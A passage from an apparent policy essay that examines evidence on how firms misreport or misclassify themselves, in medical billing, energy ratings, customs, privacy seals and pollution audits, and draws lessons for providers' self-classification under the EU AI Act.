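Other researchers looked for the same effect and did not find it. The University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don’t increase Medicare fraud, study finds* (2014) summarises the best known of these studies, by Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha. They compared 393 hospitals that had adopted electronic records with 782 similar ones that had not. Medicare billing rose at essentially the same rate in both groups, including among for-profit hospitals and others with a strong reason to bill more.

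The two results may be compatible. An increase of 0.3 per cent would be hard to detect with about 1,200 hospitals, and it is small enough that a hospital administrator could reasonably say nothing had changed.

Donald Simborg, who began designing electronic patient records in the 1960s, made a different objection in KFF Health News' *Study*. Adler-Milstein and Jha had examined only overnight stays, for which hospitals had used billing software for years. Simborg thought the risk was in emergency departments and clinics, where the tools were new. He had watched doctors use his own systems to record examinations they had not done. He thought they did this because they were in a hurry and one click filled in a page of default text, not because they were crooks. He proposed regulating the software's design, for example to make it easier for auditors to follow a doctor's steps.

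Jianjing Lin and Keith Joiner later also found evidence in the software's favour. They analysed 3.5 million recovery audits from 2009 to 2015, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. Hospitals with advanced electronic records had no more overpayments than the others, and their underpayments were 11.7 per cent lower. Lin and Joiner conclude that the systems helped hospitals to claim money they were owed. This is plausible, given that a quarter of people in the tax survey had failed to take a deduction they felt entitled to.

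But an audit may miss errors caused by templates. Auditors compare the bill with the patient's record, and part of that record comes from the template. If the template wrongly adds heart disease to the record, a bill that includes it looks correct. Only an auditor who suspects the template or checks the patient's test results would count it as an overpayment. The study is good evidence that the software corrected some bills that were too low, but weaker evidence that it made none too high.

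### When the insurer is paid by diagnosis

About half of the people in Medicare belong to private plans, known as Medicare Advantage. In traditional Medicare, most payments to doctors depend on the treatment they give. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member, and it pays more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. Insurers therefore have a reason to search members' records for every condition that raises the payment, and they use software to do so.

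Comparing risk scores between private plans and traditional Medicare would not reveal inflation, because the private plans might really have sicker members. Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, in *Upcoding* (2020), looked at whole counties instead. When people switch from traditional Medicare to a private plan, their county has the same residents with the same illnesses, so its average risk score should not change. The average rose as the private plans grew, which means that the plans recorded more illness in the same population. The plans coded more intensively where the insurer and the doctors belonged to the same organisation, probably because the person recording the diagnosis then worked for the organisation that gained from it.

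The county method could also be useful for AI. An authority cannot examine every product in a category, but it may know roughly how many recruitment tools rank people. If almost all of their makers claimed the Article 6(3) exemption, the authority would know that some were wrong without opening any files.

### AI scribes and coding tools

The newest medical tools do more of the doctor's writing. An AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the notes, and some products also suggest billing codes. According to the *Policy brief* on AI scribes and a "coding arms race", vendors first sold them as a way to save doctors' time and now increasingly promise more revenue. The company Doximity offers basic transcription free, so other vendors have to charge for something else.

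*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who did and did not use an AI scribe at one Californian health system. Adler-Milstein, who had found no inflation in 2014, was one of the researchers. DHInsights reports that the study covered 1,565 doctors and 1.2 million visits. Doctors with a scribe billed for 1.81 more relative value units a week. Medicare uses these units to price doctors' work, and the increase comes to about USD 3,044 per doctor a year.

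Part of that increase is probably extra care, since the users also saw 0.8 more patients a week. According to UCSF, where the researchers work, Holmgren considers it an open question how much comes from additional services and how much from changes in coding. The doctors had also volunteered to use the tool early, and may have been unusual in other ways. Insurers did not reject more of their claims, but insurers judge a claim largely by its documentation, which the scribe helps write.

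*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports a larger figure from a study by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates medical technology. One health system in the institute's study earned USD 1,004 more per provider each *month*, about four times the gain in the Californian study. The difference may come from the products, the patients or how each system used the tool.

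Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* describes an analysis by the data company Trilliant Health, which found that six health systems used more high-intensity codes for outpatient visits after they adopted AI scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* offers an innocent explanation, that doctors used to choose codes that were too low because their notes were incomplete or they feared prosecution for overbilling. The company had also found that higher codes were becoming more common well before most doctors had an AI scribe. One of the higher codes for emergency visits rose from 32.5 per cent of visits in 2018 to 39.6 per cent in 2023. Attributing all of a recent increase to AI would overlook that trend.

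### The argument over USD 942 million

The biggest claim comes from the insurers, who pay the bills. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports an estimate by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association that AI-assisted coding raised its member insurers' costs by USD 942 million up to 2025. The association's own wording, quoted in *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), is more cautious. It attributes the sum to a sharp increase in patients documented as having complex conditions between 2023 and 2025, and says AI tools contributed to that increase.

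About 70 per cent of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the one that brought the patient to hospital. A single blood test can support a secondary diagnosis such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, so software that scans every result will find cases that a busy doctor would not have written down.

The association then checked whether patients with the additional diagnoses received different care, and found no evidence that they did. This is a sensible test because it compares the record with something the hospital did for another reason, much as Behn compared risk estimates with interest rates. But it can't settle whether the codes were correct, because a patient can have mild anaemia that needs no treatment. The code is then correct even though it costs the insurer more and changes nothing for the patient. Whether Medicare or an insurer should pay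 extra for such a diagnosis is a question about the payment rules.

The companies that sell billing tools also blame the billing system and not AI, according to LaPointe (2026) in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), calls the claims about AI unsubstantiated and points to an ageing population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly. Both sides have money at stake, and neither has shown how many of the new codes a neutral doctor would accept.

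*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the US government's audit office, says that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify and that their effect on spending is uncertain. On the published evidence, the tools probably raise billing a little for each patient. Nobody has yet worked out how much of the increase corrects old omissions and how much is inflated billing.

### Homes just inside the better grade

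In Ireland, a home needs an energy rating before its owner can sell or rent it out. A trained assessor visits and enters details such as wall insulation and boiler type into official software, which estimates the energy the home needs per square metre per year. The software then assigns one of 15 grades from A1 to G. A home at 149 kilowatt-hours gets a B3, while a home at 151 gets a C1.

The two homes are nearly identical, but the advertisement shows only the grade in large type. Owners near a grade boundary can therefore gain much more from a small change than owners in the middle of a grade. The boundary of the AI Act's high-risk class has the same effect on providers.

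In *Bunching of Residential Building Energy Performance Certificates at Threshold Values* (2018), Matthew Collins and John Curtis used the boundaries between grades to look for manipulation in Irish ratings. Builders did not design old houses around today's grades, so there should be about as many homes slightly below each boundary as slightly above it. But the ratings cluster on the favourable side.

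Such a cluster gives an estimate of how many homes crossed the boundary. In an invented example, a smooth curve predicts 500 homes in a narrow band on each side, and the register shows 560 on the better side and 440 on the worse. About 60 homes, or 12 per cent of those expected on the worse side, have then crossed for some reason, but the method can't identify which ones.

It also can't show that anyone cheated. An owner who is renovating might add insulation until the home reaches a B3 and then stop, which is what the grades are meant to encourage. Or the assessor might do extra work on homes that just miss the grade. The software uses a cautious default value when a detail is unknown, so an assessor has good reason to look up the boiler's real efficiency if the first result is 152, but not if it is 148.

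Every entry in that second case is true, but the final figures are still biased toward a better grade, because the assessor keeps looking only while the grade is disappointing. The founders could do the same with a classification assistant by correcting the careless phrases that count against them and leaving the ones that help. Checking their final description for false statements would not reveal this.

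Researchers could apply the clustering test to Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has numerical thresholds and published results. If an unusual number of departments scored just under 50 per cent, or earned just over the 80 per cent of mitigation points needed for a deduction, that would suggest some had adjusted their answers to get the score they wanted. Researchers could not apply the test to the EU's register, because Article 6(3) sets conditions but does not use a score.

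### App developers and their privacy labels

In the last case, the software may have made self-reports more accurate. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to state what data their apps collect, and has shown their answers on a label in its App Store. Google introduced a similar "data safety" section in 2022, which developers also fill in themselves.

A "no data collected" label looks attractive, so developers have some reason to leave out some of the data their apps collect. The reward is small compared with a bank's capital or a hospital's income, and many users never look at the label. Researchers who ran apps and recorded what they sent over the internet have repeatedly found them transmitting data that their labels do not mention.

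Much of this appears to be confusion. The forms use everyday words in special senses. Under Google's rules, for instance, an app generally "collects" data only if it sends the data off the phone. Developers also build their apps partly from other companies' code, such as a component that displays advertisements. That component may send the phone's location to an advertising company through code the developer neither wrote nor read. Some developers make the opposite mistake and declare data that never leaves the phone.

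*Matcha* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that Tianshi Li and colleagues built to deal with these problems. It works inside the program in which developers write Android apps. It scans the app's code for places where the app reads or transmits personal data and shows them to the developer, who fills in what can't be determined from the code, such as what the data is used for. It then drafts the label, which the developer can still change.

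In a small user test, developers labeled their own real apps once with Google's official form and once with Matcha, and the labels were more accurate with Matcha. The developers had the same knowledge and motives both times, so the most likely reason is that the tool flagged facts they had overlooked. The test shares a limitation with the accuracy tests of AI Act tools, because the participants were volunteers whom nobody rewarded for a clean label. A developer who wanted to hide an advertising component could still edit the draft label.

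### What separates the helpful tools from the harmful ones?

The size of the reward may explain why the cases turned out differently. Banks and hospitals had a lot of money at stake and the app developers very little, but the cases also differ in nearly everything else, so comparing industries proves little. Comparisons within an industry are more informative, and the German banks provide the best one. The same group of banks, estimating the same companies' risk in the same year, gave lower figures when a lower figure saved capital, and the reward was the main thing that had changed.

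The German data also allow a rough test of how discretion affected banks' reporting. Banks could choose a basic version of the new system, in which they estimated only the chance of default, or an advanced version, in which they also estimated how much they would lose. Capital requirements tended to be lower and losses higher under the advanced version. Behn and colleagues had too few suitable loans to confirm this in their stricter comparisons, but it still counts against the idea that more freedom would have made banks report more accurately. AI providers also have a good deal of freedom in deciding what counts as a "preparatory task".

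It also matters whether the software examines the product or relies on the user's description of it. Matcha found code that developers had forgotten, which they would also have left out of their answers to a questionnaire. But the AI scribes show that direct access is not enough. A scribe processes the whole consultation and a coding tool can read every blood test, yet both may still raise the bill, because the customer is paying for a tool that finds whatever increases revenue. A tool that searched equally hard for codes the hospital should remove would be worth less to it.

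A compliance assistant for the founders could partly copy Matcha. If it read the sorter's code, it could find the function that scores each applicant, which would make it much harder for the founders to answer "no" to the question about profiling. It would still need the brochure and the sales demonstration to judge the intended purpose, and the founders would choose whether to upload them.

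## Do certificates and outside auditors correct what firms say about themselves?

A supermarket chain that doubts the founders' account of their sorter may ask for proof, since it can't read the code. The founders could show that they are on an official list of firms that have declared compliance, or pay an outsider to vouch for them. Other markets have long relied on both, and several studies have checked the paperwork against the facts.

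### Names on a public list

From 2000, an American firm could receive personal data from the EU under the Safe Harbor, a scheme the European Commission had agreed with the US Department of Commerce. The firm declared that it followed seven privacy principles, renewed the declaration each year, and appeared on a public list.

Connolly (2008), working for the privacy consultancy Galexia on *The US Safe Harbor*, downloaded all 1,597 entries in the list on 17 October 2008 and looked up each firm's website. Connolly checked only one of the seven principles, which required firms to tell people where they could take a complaint.

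| Entries left after removing | Number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,597 |
| Duplicates, lapsed members and firms that collected no EU personal data | 1,109 |
| Firms whose privacy policy was missing or did not mention the scheme | 925 |
| Firms whose policy named no complaints body | 646 |
| Firms whose complaints body was too expensive for an ordinary consumer | 539 |
| Firms that showed their policy only on request, or made outdated or misleading claims | 348 |

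Fewer than a third of the current members passed, though a firm can meet the requirement with a couple of sentences on its website. Some of the tests were strict, since a firm may not know what its complaints body charges, and one that sends out its policy on request isn't necessarily hiding anything. Even without those two tests, at most 606 firms, or 55 per cent of current members, would have passed.

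Connolly also found 206 firms whose websites claimed a membership they didn't have. Many of these firms had probably been members and left the claim up after their membership lapsed. But more than half of the claims were over a year out of date, and the oldest went back to June 2003. Connolly saw no sign that the American authorities had acted against any of the firms.

Outside certification didn't prevent this. Private seal programmes had also confirmed that 36 of the 206 firms were current Safe Harbor members. The programmes could have found the error by checking the public list.

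The scheme's legal basis favoured firms that published no privacy policy. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could pursue a firm for breaking a promise in its policy, but probably not for failing to publish a policy. An AI provider has a similar advantage if it considers its system's use unlisted and so never registers the system.

In 24 cases a firm claimed that the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified it, although the only assessment was the firm's own. This resembles tool laundering, except that the firm relies on a government list instead of software. The department had recently made such claims easier by issuing a "certification mark" for websites. Of the 26 firms that displayed the mark, 13 failed Connolly's basic test.

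Galexia (2013) later told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat since the first review, but that the number of false claims remained high. The EU's Court of Justice struck the scheme down in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance.

### Twenty invented products

Connolly examined real firms, so some of the failures could have been oversights. The US government's audit office, GAO, tested whether deliberate lies would be caught. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators invented four manufacturers and applied for a government label that marks energy-efficient products. The label was worth money because federal agencies had to buy labelled products in many categories and some buyers could claim tax credits or rebates.

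All four companies became official partners within two weeks, although they consisted of websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. The investigators then submitted 20 products that didn't exist. The programme approved 15, rejected two, and had not answered on the other three when the nine-month investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Some real businesses found the invented companies on the official website and wrote to ask about buying their products.

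One of the approved products was an alarm clock that ran on petrol. The application gave its size, about that of a small generator, and described it as "surprisingly quiet". The investigators had submitted it through an online tool, which checked the figures and alerted staff only if a figure looked unusual. The clock's energy figures were plausible, and officials accepted that probably nobody had read the description.

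Human review didn't always do better. Staff noticed that a dehumidifier's claimed efficiency was suspiciously high, but they approved it after the manufacturer told them by email that the figure was right. For a room air cleaner, the investigators left out the file number of a required safety test and later said by email that the product met the standard. The programme approved that too, although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

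Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from a third party. The programme rejected two of them, the ventilating fan and the light bulb, because staff looked for the confirmation at its source and didn't find it. The other two were the air cleaner and a string of lights, and the programme never gave an answer on the lights. The requirement for outside evidence stopped a false claim only when somebody contacted the third party.

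The test doesn't show how often real manufacturers lied, and it left out the checks made after products went on sale. Some of those checks worked, as when competitors' complaints led the Department of Energy to question how LG had tested certain refrigerators. A rival can buy a refrigerator and measure it, but the founders' competitors might have to pose as customers to see what the sorter does.

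The agencies were already planning to have outside laboratories test products in most categories before approval, and Graham, in *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher*, reports that they tightened the process after the investigation. (Officials had also hoped that a warning about prosecution would deter false applications. GAO pointed out that it cited the wrong part of the US Code and was missing from some of the forms.)

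### Goods that changed category at the border

Neither study shows whether firms choose a wrong *category* because it costs them less. An importer makes much the same decision as an AI provider, since it declares a product's type to customs and that type determines the tax. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, measured misclassification by comparing two official records of the same trade.

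When goods went from Hong Kong to mainland China, Hong Kong recorded an export and China recorded an import. China taxed the import, so the importer had a reason to understate it. For each of 1,663 products in 1998, the researchers calculated an "evasion gap":

gap = log(exports reported by Hong Kong) − log(imports reported by China)

The gap between the two records grew by about 3 per cent for every percentage point of tax. Carelessness alone should not have produced a gap that depended on the tax rate.

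That alone doesn't show misclassification, because the importer might also have understated the price or smuggled some of the goods. Fisman and Wei therefore added the average tax on similar products, meaning those that shared the first four digits of the customs code:

gap = a + b × (tax on the product) + c × (average tax on similar products)

Suppose two products are each taxed at 40 per cent, but goods similar to the first are taxed at 20 per cent and goods similar to the second at 40. An importer can save tax by relabelling the first product but not the second. If importers do this, c should be negative, because the gap should be larger where similar goods are taxed less. The estimates of c ranged from −3 to −4.6, while b rose to between 5.3 and 8.3.

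Running the same test on quantities instead of values helps to show what happened to the goods. If Hong Kong reports 100 crates of a highly taxed chair part and 100 of a lightly taxed one, and China reports 70 and 130, the totals match but 30 crates have changed category. The real data fit this pattern. Higher taxes didn't reduce the total quantity that importers declared, but they did lead importers to declare some heavily taxed goods under similar categories with lower taxes.

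Furniture provided a natural check because China adopted uniform tax rates for it in 1997. In 1996 the highest and lowest rates within a narrow furniture category differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64 per cent higher for the products with the highest rates. In 1997 that difference in the evasion gap fell to about 3 per cent. Importers presumably knew as much about their products as before, but they no longer gained by misdescribing them.

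The trade records were noisy because most of Hong Kong's exports to China came from elsewhere, and Chinese customs sometimes recorded these goods as Hong Kong's own. Fisman and Wei argue that this shouldn't bias the result, because the tax was the same either way. When they compared changes between 1997 and 1998, the effect of taxes on similar products had the same sign but was statistically weaker.

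This is the most direct evidence in any of these industries that people underclassify because the lower class is cheaper. Confused importers also make mistakes, but they have no reason to make more of them when the neighbouring category carries a lower tax. However, the method can't distinguish lies from wishful readings of the customs code, or identify individual wrong declarations.

To use it on AI systems, an authority would need a second description of each product from someone who gains nothing from a low risk classification. The supermarket's instructions to its recruiters might work, if they explain how to use the sorter's ranking.

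The results also bear on how strict the high-risk duties should be. Raising the average tax in the sample from 36 to 37 per cent, a 2.8 per cent increase, would have cut declared imports by about 3 per cent, so China would have collected slightly less tax. Stricter duties on high-risk AI might similarly protect fewer people if enough providers left the high-risk class to avoid them. The data showed little sign of evasion at low tax rates, perhaps because evasion has a fixed cost that small savings don't cover.

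### Seals and the sites that want them

Firms usually choose and pay the outsiders who assess them, as AI providers will when they need a notified body, so outside assessment may not correct what firms say about themselves. The American company TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman compared TRUSTe's customers with other sites in a sample of more than 500,000 popular ones. SiteAdvisor, a service that warned people about problems such as spam and harmful downloads, rated 5.4 per cent of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest.

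Seeing the seal should therefore have made a visitor who knew nothing else about a site slightly more wary. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman attributes this to which sites apply. A site that people would otherwise avoid gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop does, so if the certifier checks little, the sites with the most to hide are the keenest to apply. Sites with the seal were still less trustworthy when Edelman allowed for popularity and looked only at more complex commercial sites.

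Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before being certified. Both sets of figures may be correct. TRUSTe judged whether a site gave people an informed choice about their data, and a site could rewrite its policy to meet that standard while still sending spam. Most certified sites were harmless by SiteAdvisor's measure.

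A voluntary badge for lower-risk AI could attract the same kind of customer. The maker of a holiday-pay calculator has little use for a badge because nobody suspects its product, but the founders of the sorting firm would probably get one before launch.

### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), mainly a study of pollution audits, summarises two tests of whether who pays affects the ratings.

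Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Since both agencies rated the same companies, the difference can't simply reflect safer companies choosing one agency. Different methods could contribute to the difference, but they wouldn't alone explain why it was larger when the agency had more business to lose.

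Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors. The team that monitored these securities after their sale judged them more accurately than the team that rated them for the client, so the agency had better information than it gave to investors. The more the two teams differed in accuracy on a security, the more likely the agency was to downgrade it later.

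Neither test isolates ratings shopping, in which a borrower approaches several agencies and uses the best result. As with the banks competing for a loan, this can create a bias even if every agency is honest. Suppose several agencies judge a bond independently, and their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one step on the rating scale. The best of three ratings will be 0.85 steps too high on average, and the best of five 1.16 steps. Halving the errors would halve the bias. Shopping would therefore help providers most with borderline AI products, on which honest assessors disagree most.

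In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would be paid upfront for their ratings. This gives an agency less reason to please a borrower who might otherwise leave without paying, but the borrower still chooses which agency to approach next time.

### A dispute over automated compliance reports

Software now prepares much of the evidence that firms show to outside assessors. Delve, an American start-up, sells automated compliance services. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claims to have worked for one of its former clients alleged that Delve invented evidence of security controls and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them, and that the audit firms approved the reports without real checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

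Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims, according to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that Delve attributed the similarity between clients' reports to standard industry templates, and that several clients announced they were moving to competitors.

The dispute is poor evidence about how common false reports are, because it concerns one company and rests largely on an anonymous account. But if, as Delve says, honest reports share most of their wording because they come from a template, a customer can't tell from the wording whether an auditor examined the firm. The customer would have to contact the auditor and ask to see the work.

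### Auditors whom the factory didn't choose

Duflo and colleagues were able to change who chose and paid the auditors of factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

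The system had strict rules on paper. An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories hired their own auditors and reported paying them about INR 24,000 (USD 480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly INR 40,000, so many auditors evidently hadn't taken all the measurements.

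The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers, not the factory, assigned the auditor, and did so at random.
- A central fund paid a fixed fee of INR 45,000, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later, without announcing the visit. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
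- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received INR 52,500 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the least accurate quarter INR 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same engineers also made unannounced back-checks at factories that still hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported that 93 per cent of factories were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from a boiler's chimney. In the back-checks, 59 per cent were over the limit.

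The auditors' figures also clustered in a band between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a factory looks compliant but not suspiciously clean:

| Who chose the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The factory | 73 per cent | 19 per cent |
| The researchers | 39 per cent | 14 per cent |

The Irish energy ratings don't show whether such a cluster reflects real improvements. In Gujarat, most of the reported cluster was absent from the second measurement.

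Across all the pollutants, auditors hired by the factories falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent. On average, these auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system removed nearly 70 per cent of that difference.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once. They reported higher pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

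### Which part of the reform mattered?

The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract customers, and without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing figures.

Some separate evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helps. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The bonus was not assigned at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump, but reported pollution did not jump at the other factories.

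These results look more hopeful than the laboratory evidence on auditors' bias, in which rewarding accuracy failed to remove the bias. This is probably because the two groups made different kinds of error. Auditors who write down readings they never took know they are doing so and can stop when their pay changes, whereas the advisers in the laboratory believed their slanted estimates. An assessor who has to decide whether ranking applicants is "preparatory" may be more like those advisers. Back-checks could establish whether the sorter ranks people, but a second assessor could only add another opinion on whether that ranking legally counts as "preparatory".

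### Did the factories pollute less?

When the researchers measured pollution about six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The reduction in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that several of the economists belong to, reports an overall reduction of 28 per cent.

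A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this reduction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings were real, since the same factories had polluted heavily before.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which reduced their emissions but often stayed over the limit. The way the regulator enforced the limits explains this. It rarely threatened to close a factory that exceeded a limit by less than half, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or ordered the power cut off over 70 per cent of the time. Accurate audits therefore gave factories a reason to avoid the readings that led to punishment. Providers would have much less reason to change their products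 if an AI authority did not act on accurate classifications.

Better auditors can't correct a firm's claims if the firm submits no audit. Around 30 per cent of factories in both groups submitted none in a given year, even though the rules allowed the regulator to close them for it. Among the factories that hired their own auditors, the dirtiest seem to have been especially likely not to submit one.

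The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost USD 1,300 per factory and brought benefits of USD 7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They also warn that two years may be too short to judge the reform, because auditors and the engineers who check them could eventually collude.

India has since adopted parts of the idea nationally. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that new rules provide for random assignment of auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in the rules, both in transparency and in who holds which powers, could undermine the auditors' credibility.

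Gujarat's regulator was the first to act. In 2012 its leaders approved random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and they put the changes into practice in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. J-PAL reports that the regulator also commissioned software to assign auditors at random, so that neither the auditors nor its officials can influence who audits which factory.

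## What makes firms classify themselves honestly?

Randomly assigning auditors improved audits in Gujarat, but a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption has no auditor. It classifies its own system and is solely responsible for the classification. The European Commission's draft guidelines make no exception for a firm that followed advice from a lawyer or software.

The software's supplier is unlikely to share responsibility for a firm's classification. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, prosecutors asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether it could give legal advice. It answered that it could not and that the user should consult a qualified attorney. A disclaimer like this protects the vendor and weakens a firm's excuse, because a firm that has read "this is not legal advice" can hardly claim later that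 it took the software's classification for legal advice.

### Blaming the software

No AI Act decision has yet dealt with a provider that blamed a compliance assistant, but American taxpayers have blamed their tax software since at least the 1990s. In *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (U.S. Tax Court, 2000), a taxpayer had left out a USD 64,054 gain on the sale of his home and deducted USD 11,000 for buying a horse. He admitted these errors but argued that the tax form was complicated and that he had used a tax program. The court upheld a 20 per cent negligence penalty on these items because such software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it".

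Bunney avoided the penalty on another item for a reason unrelated to software. He had withdrawn USD 125,000 from his retirement accounts and paid most of it to his former wife, who owned half of the accounts under state law. He thought she owed the tax on her half. The court had never decided this question, and the IRS had taken a view in its letters that conflicted with the court's eventual answer. Bunney lost and had to pay the tax, but he owed no penalty on that half because his position had a reasonable basis. A position can meet this standard if it is "arguable, but fairly unlikely to prevail in court".

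The U.S. Tax Court accepted the software excuse in *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011). Kurt Olsen was a government patent attorney whose wife had received interest from a trust, reported on a form the couple had never seen. He upgraded his tax program to handle the form and entered the trust's name and tax number correctly, but he made a mistake in the remaining entries, and the interest didn't appear on the return. He reviewed the return and ran the program's checks, which missed the error. The court cancelled a USD 1,859 penalty. It also noted that Olsen held a security clearance, which gave him a strong reason to report his income properly.

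*Olsen* does not bind other courts, and Marr argues in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* that it was wrongly decided. A court later quoted *Bunney* in rejecting another taxpayer's attempt to blame the tax program TurboTax, according to The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software*.

Founders who described their sorter fully, ticked one wrong box and then checked the result would be in Olsen's position. Founders who typed "organises applications" for a product that ranks people would be closer to Bunney's. But American tax law penalises carelessness, while the AI Act does not penalise a provider that corrects an honest mistake in time.

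### Can an authority obtain the prompts?

The founders' prompts and discarded verdicts would be the best evidence of how they reached their classification. *Heppner* suggests that American authorities could often obtain them. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude to work out a possible defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect them. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep users' prompts and disclose them to authorities, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. The protection for material prepared for litigation did not apply either, because his lawyers had not asked him to use Claude.

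Other courts have been more protective. *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes June 2026 rulings in which judges in Texas and New York refused to make people hand over their chats. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* reports a similar federal decision. But all three cases concerned people preparing for a lawsuit, and Spencer Fane warns that the analysis is entirely different when someone uses AI for regulatory compliance. A founder who fills in a classification questionnaire before launch is not preparing for a lawsuit, so these rulings would probably not help.

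The founders might be better protected if they asked their lawyer to run the assistant. Judge Rakoff left open whether a chatbot used at a lawyer's direction could count as the lawyer's agent, which would make the exchanges privileged. That would be an easy way to hide a series of discarded results, although the lawyer would know about them.

None of this binds European authorities. In EU competition investigations, the Court of Justice has limited privilege to communications with independent lawyers. If the same rule applies in AI investigations, a founder's own conversation with a chatbot would not be privileged.

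Even a clear right to see the prompts is little use if nobody kept them. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports an American ruling about an expert witness whose team used AI prompts to choose which documents she read. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, but no complete record of them existed. The AI Act has a similar gap, because an exempted provider must document its assessment but doesn't have to keep the attempts it abandoned.

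### When firms have reported themselves

Some firms volunteer information that could get them penalised. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for facilities that find a violation, disclose it promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, count nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to report toxic emissions, and others had sent hazardous waste to unauthorised sites.

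Toffel and Short examined what happened after facilities disclosed violations under the Clean Air Act. Regulators scrutinised these facilities less, especially if their past record was good, and the facilities' compliance records improved. This improvement is hard to interpret alone, because a facility with fewer inspections will usually have fewer recorded violations even if it hasn't changed.

A 2008 version of the research, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tracked abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that should depend less on inspectors. These events became less common at facilities that had committed to policing themselves. However, Toffel and Short found evidence of both this decline and the lighter scrutiny only at facilities with clean records, not at those with worse histories. The published article of the same title (Toffel and Short, 2011)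 concludes that self-reporting firms improved enough to suggest that they deserved the lighter enforcement.

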